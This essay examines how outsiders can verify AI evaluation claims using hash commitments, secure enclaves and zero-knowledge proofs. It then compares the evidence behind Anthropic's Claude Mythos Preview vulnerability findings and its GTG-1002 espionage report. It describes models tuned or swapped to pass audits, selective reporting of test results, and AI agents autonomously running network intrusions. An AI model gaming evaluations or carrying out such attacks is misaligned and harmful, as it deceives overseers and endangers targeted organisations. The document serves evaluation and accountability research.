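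None of the projects described here reports a paired check of this kind. The comparison in WMDP comes closest, but its public and private questions are not matched pairs. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one, but it does so to test whether models refuse too much. A good model should refuse the adversarial prompt and answer the harmless one, whereas in a validation test both members of a pair should get the same verdict. Someone may have published such a test elsewhere, but an evaluator who offers sanitised cases as evidence should supply one for those particular cases.

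## Cryptographic and hardware proofs: verifying a result without seeing the material

When an outside evaluator tests a commercial model, one side usually has to expose a secret. The developer can store any cases the evaluator sends to its servers, and the evaluator can copy the model if the developer hands it over. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem.

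A mutual privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs some of what the model's owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs some of what the evaluator wants to keep private. The owner typically wants to protect the model's weights, design and safeguards. The evaluator wants to protect the test cases and sometimes the method. The owner may not need to read the test cases, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and checking this by watching the evaluator's requests reveals the cases.

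Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars had software that detected official emissions tests and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It can promise not to keep the evaluator's requests, but the evaluator can't verify the promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 and withheld their fully private set.

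Secrecy between the two sides can also limit what an audit finds. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators more access and information instead, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. The two sides could also let a neutral intermediary see everything, if they can agree on one. Cryptography and special hardware can do part of the intermediary's job.

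### Hash commitments

A hash commitment fixes the content of a document without showing it. Suppose the laboratory wants to prove later that it wrote its 100 attack cases before it tested system S.

1. It puts the cases in a file, m, and picks a long random value, r.
2. It computes c = H(r, m), where H is a hash function, publishes c, and keeps r and m secret.
3. When the cases are safe to release, it publishes r and m.
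4. Anyone can compute H(r, m) and compare the answer with c.

A good commitment is hiding, meaning c reveals nothing useful about m, and binding, meaning the laboratory can't later produce a different document that matches c. With a 256-bit hash, finding any two documents with the same code would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Without the random value, an outsider can discover a short document from its commitment by guessing. Suppose m is one of 10,000 guessable phrases, such as a product name followed by a type of flaw, and the laboratory publishes H(m). Anyone can hash all 10,000 phrases on a laptop in under a second and see which result matches. If the laboratory includes a secret, random 256-bit value r in the hash, a guesser would have to try up to 2^256 values of r for each phrase. Thresholds like those OpenAI said it had registered before testing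 gpt-oss would also be easy to guess without r if they were whole-number percentages, which have only 101 possible values.

The laboratory can also commit to each of its 100 cases separately, with a different random value for each. An auditor could then pick ten at random and ask the laboratory to open only those, which would keep the other 90 secret. If 20 of the 100 were badly written, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them.

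A commitment proves that a document existed in its exact form by the date the code appeared, if someone other than the laboratory can vouch for that date. It doesn't prove that the content is true, since the laboratory could commit to a false report. The laboratory could also commit to two contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many commitments it made. Nobody can force it to open any of them, which also matters for the commitments Anthropic has published, discussed in the next section.

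### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor where a secret model can be run on a secret test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the two features that make this possible.

The first is isolation. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the machine can see only the encrypted data.

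The second is a signed measurement, known as an attestation. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip signs these hashes with a private key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed report also contains a number chosen by the person who requested the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

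To test system S, the developer and the evaluator would each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the program they had agreed on. The developer would then send the encrypted model into the enclave, and the evaluator would send the encrypted cases. The program would run the cases, release the agreed result and shut down.

A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. To check whether the program copies the cases, the evaluator also needs its source code, and must be able to rebuild the program from that code and get the same hash. Sharing source code is a problem for a developer whose software contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code while a checking tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

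### Enclaves in practice

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for such exchanges, tried the approach in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's tests. Writing, approving and running the test with everyone on a call took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the material and running the computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The evaluator could see the model's design, so the pilot was more a test of how two organisations could agree on a computation than of how well real secrets would be protected.

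Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran larger tests on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a higher-precision version on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

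Most of that difference came from the lack of a GPU. Running the same compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, so the enclave multiplied the cost by about 2.2. The model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, with 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU, where it ran at higher precision and with a different context size. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times.

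In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an evaluation of the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. The model ran in an enclave with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

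The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, puts the computing overhead below 5%, but this is a general figure from NVIDIA, not a measurement from the pilot. The report gives neither the model's size nor its scores. It is more forthcoming about the gaps in the protection:

- Google's software for running the model used proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or have it checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
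- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild a given version and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company unless that company colludes with the chip maker. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI still had to trust it in several places where the design aims to make trust unnecessary. The arrangement protects well against accidental copying, such as a server log that ends up in training data, but less well against a deliberate attempt to obtain the prompts.

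Larger models will be harder to test this way. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which 40 billion parameters would fill at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as the next step, but the team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model. Both teams found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' material, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

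### Hardware flaws and leaks through the result

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks published between 2021 and 2025 that exploited patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts, and memory addresses that secretly pointed to the same place. The signed measurement covers the firmware version, so an evaluator can refuse a machine with a known flaw, but this doesn't protect against flaws nobody has reported. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing secrets could also produce genuine-looking reports for tests that never took place.

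Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three designs, independently of the others. To fake matching results, the attacker would have to break all three, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But breaking any one would expose the model or the test, and the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

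Even a sound enclave can leak information through the result itself. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A dishonest evaluator could write scoring code that encodes part of the model's weights in the score, but would learn less than one byte per run. Full responses can carry much more information. If they included word probabilities, the evaluator could use the attack that revealed the widths of OpenAI's models. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't stop customers from extracting information about a model through their prompts.

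Releasing only a score limits such leaks, but then nobody can re-score the outputs. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists differential privacy among the possible safeguards, which adds random noise to published results so that readers can't infer any single secret item. With only 100 cases, enough noise to hide one of them could also hide a real difference between two models.

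### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to its model's weights, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that these weights gave the stated output. Anyone can check the proof without relying on a trusted chip, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Checking can take much less work than repeating the calculation, because a wrong answer almost never passes a random test. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way would take 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, v, and check whether

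A(Bv) = Cv,

which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near two billion, a wrong C passes this check at most about once in two billion tries. In this simple version the verifier sees all three matrices. A zero-knowledge system applies related checks to committed values and adds random masking to keep them hidden.

A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without further contact with whoever made it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used these proofs to show that models with fixed, private weights reached stated performance or fairness scores on public inputs.

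Zero-knowledge proofs solve only half of the mutual privacy problem. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the method assumes the model's owner can see the whole audit. The developer needs the cases because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. A proof could convince the public that system S failed 30 cases without revealing S's weights, but it couldn't keep an outside evaluator's cases from S's developer.

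### What the proofs cost

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times for versions of GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time for Llama-2-7B using an older system, zkLLM. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies such proofs to a model ten times that size by proving only a sample of its calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

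| Model | Time to produce the proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads | 16 tokens |
| Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | 388 seconds | One run of the model |
| Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds on ordinary processors | 5 of 163 parts of the calculation, with at most 8 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 4,096 tokens, without fully hiding the weights |
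| Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters), with FlashProve | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 | By default, the choice of one token after a 1,024-token text; hides the weights |

These times can't be used to rank the systems because the machines and tasks differ. FlashProve is fast on such a large model partly because the model uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve may not have been the first to reach this scale. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described a provable version of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek models vary greatly in size.

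Proving remains much slower than running the model. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text on a standard system. The cost can still be modest. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If S were the size of Qwen2.5-32B and each case took 4,096 tokens, proving one response to each of the 100 cases would cost $6.40 and take about two and a half hours on one GPU. Proving 100 attempts per case would cost $640 and take nearly 11 days.

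Proofs for tests of agents are much further from being practical. The longest sequence that Solberg reports for Sable has 16,384 tokens, while transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face ran to several million. Long sequences also take longer per token. Sable needed 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384 tokens, but 253 seconds for the same number split into four sequences. A proof about the model's calculation does not show whether the websites and tools the agent used behaved as the laboratory reports.

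Proving only a sample of the calculation saves work, but it is likely to catch only widespread cheating. The run on Llama-2-70B proved two fixed parts and three random ones. If a developer had falsified one part other than the fixed two, the random sample would have had about a 2% chance of including it. If the developer had falsified half of the parts, the chance of catching at least one would have been about 88%.

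Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so 10,000 responses from system S would use half of that allowance. Sable is therefore meant for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to them can serve at most 688,127 batches.

These systems work with whole numbers, but companies normally run their models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run. The developer therefore converts the model first, and the proof covers the converted version, which behaves slightly differently. On one standard text collection, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of its model differed from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

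Solberg's converted versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But security results may be less stable, as Evertz and colleagues found when they tested compressed versions of CodeLlama. A proof that the converted version of S resisted an attack is therefore weak evidence about the original. If the developer serves the converted version to its customers, the proof applies directly to the model they use.

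Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove the original model's calculation instead. His system would check random samples of the calculation and allow for normal rounding errors. By default, it accepts responses in which just under half of the computation is wrong. The system is mainly meant to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and it may be strict enough for that, but it can't confirm that a particular answer is correct. Song also identifies a leak in systems that prove a converted model's calculation. When the converted model disagrees with the original, an honest company can't produce a proof, and each failure reveals something about the hidden calculation.

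### What a valid proof leaves open

Hash commitments, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can together establish that a stated program gave a stated result on committed inputs, but not that the test was good. The laboratory could commit to 100 weak attacks, run them honestly, and obtain a valid proof that S resisted them all. A proof also can't reveal a careless scoring rule.

In a double-blind test, even the developer can't point out a faulty case, so someone with access to the cases has to judge them, just as someone has to check sanitised cases against the originals. If S fails, the developer needs more than a score to repair the flaw, so the evaluator may still have to disclose the cases privately afterwards.

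A laboratory can also run several tests and publish a valid proof of only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study in which a leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, and published only the best. A proof of that version's result would have been valid without revealing the others. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing each audit's result and attestation in a public log, which would make selective reporting harder if the laboratory had to register every test before seeing its result.

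The tested model may not be the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company may have a commercial reason to swap versions, because the model that sells best may not do best in an audit. A double-blind test doesn't prevent this, because the developer still supplies the model and could choose an unusually cautious one.

Schnabl and colleagues would address this by serving customers from an enclave too. The enclave would compare the hash of its model with the hash from the audit and would not start if they differed. Each answer would then come with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. A zero-knowledge proof with every answer could provide a similar link. Either method would require the company to run its whole service this way, adding overhead to every request. The hashes would also have to cover the system prompt and safety filters, since changing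 those can alter the system's behaviour without changing the weights. After any change to the prompt, filters or model, the old audit would no longer match the deployed system, and the evaluator would have to repeat the test.

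## Two disputed findings compared: Claude Mythos Preview and the GTG-1002 espionage report

Anthropic has made two claims about AI and hacking that outsiders disputed, and it withheld much of the evidence for both. In April 2026, it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. In November 2025, it had reported that a state-linked group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude to run a largely automated espionage campaign. Because the April claim is about what a model can do, other people can check it by testing the model or examining the flaws. Checking Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, a past event, requires records that Anthropic or the victims hold.

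### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers have similar tools.

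Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They claim that the flaws are real, that the model found them unaided, that it is better at finding flaws than other models, and that there are thousands of them.

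The researchers put each program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They started different copies of the model on different files, beginning with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Most of the flaws were errors in how a program handles memory, which a standard testing tool can confirm automatically, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the model's judgment. They looked for unknown flaws partly because the model couldn't have memorised them in training.

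Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the findings needed no human help after the first prompt. A finding can therefore count as "unaided" even if people chose the program and built the search system. Outsiders would need the run transcripts to confirm even this limited claim.

### The hash commitments, and how many Anthropic has opened

The April post included 15 hash commitments to reports and exploits that Anthropic was keeping secret. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible. For any flaw it had already reported when the post appeared on 7 April, that period ended by 20 August. The researchers admitted in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what a file contains, and that the files could be empty.

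Anthropic's later dashboard doesn't track those 15 commitments separately. It also uses a longer type of hash, so nobody can match the April hashes directly to its entries. One April hash covers a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that separates a cloud company's customers from one another. The dashboard now lists a repaired flaw in Firecracker, which is a virtual machine monitor. It may be the same flaw, but only someone who hashes the original document can show that.

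The dashboard has a much larger ledger of commitments, with 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic reveals a finding's identity only when the disclosure period ends, and it gives no total for the commitments it has opened. By 2 November, it had listed 95 public CVE records for 91 separate findings, so it had opened at least 91 findings, or just over 1% of the ledger. The real number is higher because some opened findings have another kind of advisory or none.

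An opened entry is good evidence that the flaw is real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each committed document contains, including the project, the code version, a technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Anyone can check the document against its hash and test that version of the software. But the list doesn't include the model's name or a transcript of its work, and the dashboard also covers other Claude models. An opened entry therefore doesn't prove that Mythos found the flaw, or that it did so without help.

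The dates are also weaker evidence than they look. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. To verify when Anthropic had a finding, a reader needs a dated copy of the ledger from a third party.

Anthropic can also withdraw a commitment without ever revealing the finding behind it. The hash stays on the ledger, so the company can't quietly delete its failures, but readers see only the hash and its date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in about early September, VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 marked as fixed. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were valid. The inference is uncertain, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash.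 If Anthropic published a reason for every withdrawal, without describing the flaw, readers could tell false alarms from corrections.

### UK AISI's test of the model

UK AISI had access to Mythos Preview and used its own tests, so its results don't depend on Anthropic's choice of examples. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

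This supports the claim that Mythos can carry out a long attack by itself once someone gives it a target and network access. It doesn't confirm any of the flaws in real software, because experts built the test network and its weaknesses. The network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second test range, which simulates industrial equipment.

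The result also supports the claim that Mythos is better than other models, but less firmly than the word "first" suggests. Opus 4.6 completed none of its 10 attempts, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.21 when comparing that with Mythos's 3 successes. The averages use more of the data, but a reader would need each run's result to calculate how likely the gap between them is to arise by chance.

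A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes its results of 6 completions in 10 attempts on the company network and 3 in 10 on the industrial one. The rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37). Still, no model had completed the industrial network before, so the model had now succeeded on two simulated networks instead of one.

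### What Mozilla and curl found

Maintainers have also judged some of the flaws that Mythos reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos, more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's own account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), describes an "unprecedented number" of security bugs that Mozilla fixed with the help of Mythos "and other AI models". It adds that only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly regarded AI-written bug reports as unwanted slop.

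Mozilla's repairs are strong evidence that the flaws are real, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. According to daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Mozilla's post, the team built a system around the models to create and run test cases and dismiss false alarms. The team started this work with Opus 4.6. If the system improved between the two releases, or if Mozilla searched more of the code, some of the tenfold increase came from Mozilla's engineers.

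Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, had a very different experience. He opened *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by stressing that there was only one. Garrity reports that of five reported findings, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. In a passage reposted on Bubbles, a link-sharing site, he called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". He also wrote that he had signed a contract for access, but after weeks of delay he received an offer involving someone else instead. He could therefore judge the five reports as a maintainer, but he couldn't vary the prompts or run the model again.

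These five reports were not typical of Anthropic's findings. In May, Anthropic reported that 90.6% of the serious findings reviewers had assessed were valid. If every report had that chance of being valid, three or more false alarms in five would occur less than 1% of the time. The curl reports may not have been through the same review, or a small, heavily tested program may leave a model with little to find except false alarms. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that Stenberg and other experts favoured the view that curl was unusually secure. It also reports that earlier AI tools had found more problems in curl than Mythos did, but those tools searched first, so this doesn't show that they were better.

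### Finding the showcased flaws with smaller models

AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding flaws, tested whether cheaper models could have done what Anthropic described. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models AISLE tried detected a flaw Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. One had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model recovered the core of the reasoning behind a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

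Critics of Mythos cited these results widely. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE had told the models which parts of the code to look at, described the kind of flaw to look for and given them hints. This makes the task much easier. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model always recognises the flaw when shown it, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless functions. The model would look perfect if tested only on the flawed function, but running it on the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms along with the one real warning.

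AISLE answered with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*, using a tool called nano-analyzer that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. In repeated tests, the tool detected the same FreeBSD flaw with models as small as before. AISLE already knew about the flaw, so it could have tuned the tool to find it, even unintentionally. The tool also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, and these are better evidence because nobody could have tuned it to find them. AISLE published the tool, so outsiders can measure its false alarms.

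These experiments weaken the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws. They provide less evidence about its ability to exploit them, which Anthropic presented as the larger advance. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked but was far worse at writing exploits. When they gave both models the same flaws in an older version of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, on a test copy that lacked some of the browser's defences. Anthropic also reports that Mythos ranks first at developing exploits on two academic benchmarks, but it supported the development of both benchmarks.

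UK AISI also found a gap between leading models and those with downloadable weights. It judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a downloadable model, comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. AISI cautioned that this lag doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even a real five-month lead may not last, so the claim that Mythos is better needs a date and a list of rival models.

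### How many flaws there are

In the first weeks, outsiders could confirm very little of the number. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile commentary, pointed out that Anthropic's 244-page document on the model contained no count of zero-day flaws and no false-positive rate. VulnCheck searched the public CVE records in April and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers, one of which explicitly mentioned Project Glasswing. A low public count was expected while the flaws remained unrepaired, so it didn't count against the claim, though it did little to support it.

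The dashboard now gives several counts, the largest of which is 60 times the smallest. They cover open-source software and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| What Anthropic counts | Number on 2 November 2026 | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Findings confirmed as valid, out of 6,376 reviewed | 6,009 | Six security firms that Anthropic engaged |
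| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Security firms for 1,862; no independent check for the other 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 | Nobody, since a reply may not confirm the flaw |
| Reported flaws known to be repaired | 629 | The maintainers |

The 6,009 confirmed findings support the claim of "thousands" of real flaws, if readers trust firms that work for Anthropic. The number includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to repair. The 629 repairs are more reliable evidence, but they understate the total because maintainers are still working through the reports. Anthropic says its partners had also found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software by May, but outsiders can check few of those.

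The number of serious flaws is less certain. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, but Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first.

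Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic replies that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't know. Even so, the maintainers' ratings are a better guide to how many flaws could do great harm, because maintainers know how the software is used.

Garrity noticed that some of Anthropic's totals disagreed. The dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws while the ledger showed only 202, and the lists of CVE records didn't match either. Anthropic has since corrected part of its data, lowering three totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates. An outsider could notice such problems because Anthropic had published a ledger detailed enough for someone to count the entries.

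### GTG-1002: an incident with one source

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) appeared on 13 November, two months after the company noticed suspicious activity. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic also said that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Piscitello, in *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, quotes the company's claim that this was the first documented case in which an AI agent gained access to "confirmed high-value targets" for intelligence collection.

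Independent security researchers objected that they had no way to check the claims in Anthropic's GTG-1002 report. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses the attackers used and the hashes of their files. Other companies search their own logs for these traces, and a match gives the report some outside support. The critics complained that Anthropic's report included no indicators, so a company that suspected it was a target couldn't use the report to find out.

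The usual reason for withholding an attack applies only weakly here, because a list of addresses helps defenders block an attacker and contains no payload. An investigator might still keep the list private to protect victims' identities or to avoid revealing what it knows about the group. The indicators might also have been of little use if the attackers used common tools and rented servers. These possibilities don't establish why Anthropic left the indicators out.

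The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. This private sharing partly answers the complaint, because the recipients may have learned enough to protect themselves. It doesn't help readers judge Anthropic's report unless a recipient says publicly what it received and whether its own records matched.

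None of the recipients appears to have done so. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, credits *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) to Anthropic, and the related reports it displays also come from Anthropic. Summaries by law firms and trade magazines add no confirmation, since they all draw on the same account.

Indicators alone could have shown that an attacker reached certain organisations, but not how much of the work Claude did. For that, an outsider would need the records of the attackers' sessions with Claude and a rule for measuring automation. Suppose people choose the target and approve four important decisions, while an agent issues 995 commands. The agent performed over 99% of the actions, but people made every decision that determined where the attack went. An outsider with the session records could calculate the agent's share by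 either measure. The claim of Chinese state sponsorship would need different evidence, such as links to earlier attacks or confirmation from an intelligence agency.

The later tests of Mythos make the GTG-1002 account more plausible because they show that a Claude model can complete long attacks on weakly defended networks. They can't confirm that the campaign took place, since they only show what a newer model can do. GTG-1002 used an earlier model in 2025, and its human operators could step in when Claude got stuck.

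### The two findings side by side

| Kind of evidence | Mythos Preview | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved record | Opened ledger entries describe the flaws and how to reproduce them, but not the runs that found them | No public indicators or session records for outsiders to check |
| Controlled access | UK AISI and about 50 partners could use the model | Private sharing with agencies and partners; what they could examine is unclear |
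| Independent evaluator | UK AISI completed its own tests and published the results | No public report by an outside investigator appears to exist |
| Coordinated disclosure | Maintainers repaired 629 reported flaws, some of which Anthropic has described publicly | Notices to affected organisations, which readers can't examine |
| Sanitised case | General descriptions of unrepaired flaws | An account of the campaign that doesn't let readers identify and question each victim |
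| Cryptographic proof | 15 commitments in April and a ledger of 7,349 entries, mostly unopened | No known commitments |
| Confirmation by those affected | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws; curl's maintainer accepted one of five findings | No known public confirmation by a victim |
| Attempts by others to get the same result | AISLE's smaller models detected some of the same flaws, at first with help | An outsider can't repeat a past campaign |

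The evidence on Mythos mostly supports the claim that the flaws are real. It is less consistent about the model's advantage over other models, partly because the sources measured different things. AISLE tested whether other models could recognise flaws, UK AISI tested complete attacks on a simulated network, and Mozilla counted the flaws found by a whole system of models, tools and engineers. The claim that Mythos worked unaided still rests mainly on Anthropic's description, though UK AISI's results support it for attacks on test networks. The number of flaws depends on whether one counts candidates, confirmed findings or repairs.

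Anthropic supplied the GTG-1002 report's account of the attacks, estimate of Claude's role and attribution to China, and readers can't check any of them against a separate public source. The report is therefore unverified, but not necessarily false. Anthropic was well placed to see how the attackers used Claude, and it had some reason not to publicise the misuse of its own product, although the story also drew attention to the company's skill at detecting threats.

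Anthropic at first withheld almost all the technical details of the Mythos flaws too, so the amount withheld doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two cases. Maintainers and UK AISI could reach their own conclusions about Mythos and publish them. Outsiders could have had a similar role in the espionage case, even though nobody could rerun the attack. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face announced the intrusion itself and kept records that investigators could compare with OpenAI's. If even one of GTG-1002's targets had publicly confirmed the dates and the intrusion, that would have provided the same kind of check without revealing how the attack worked.
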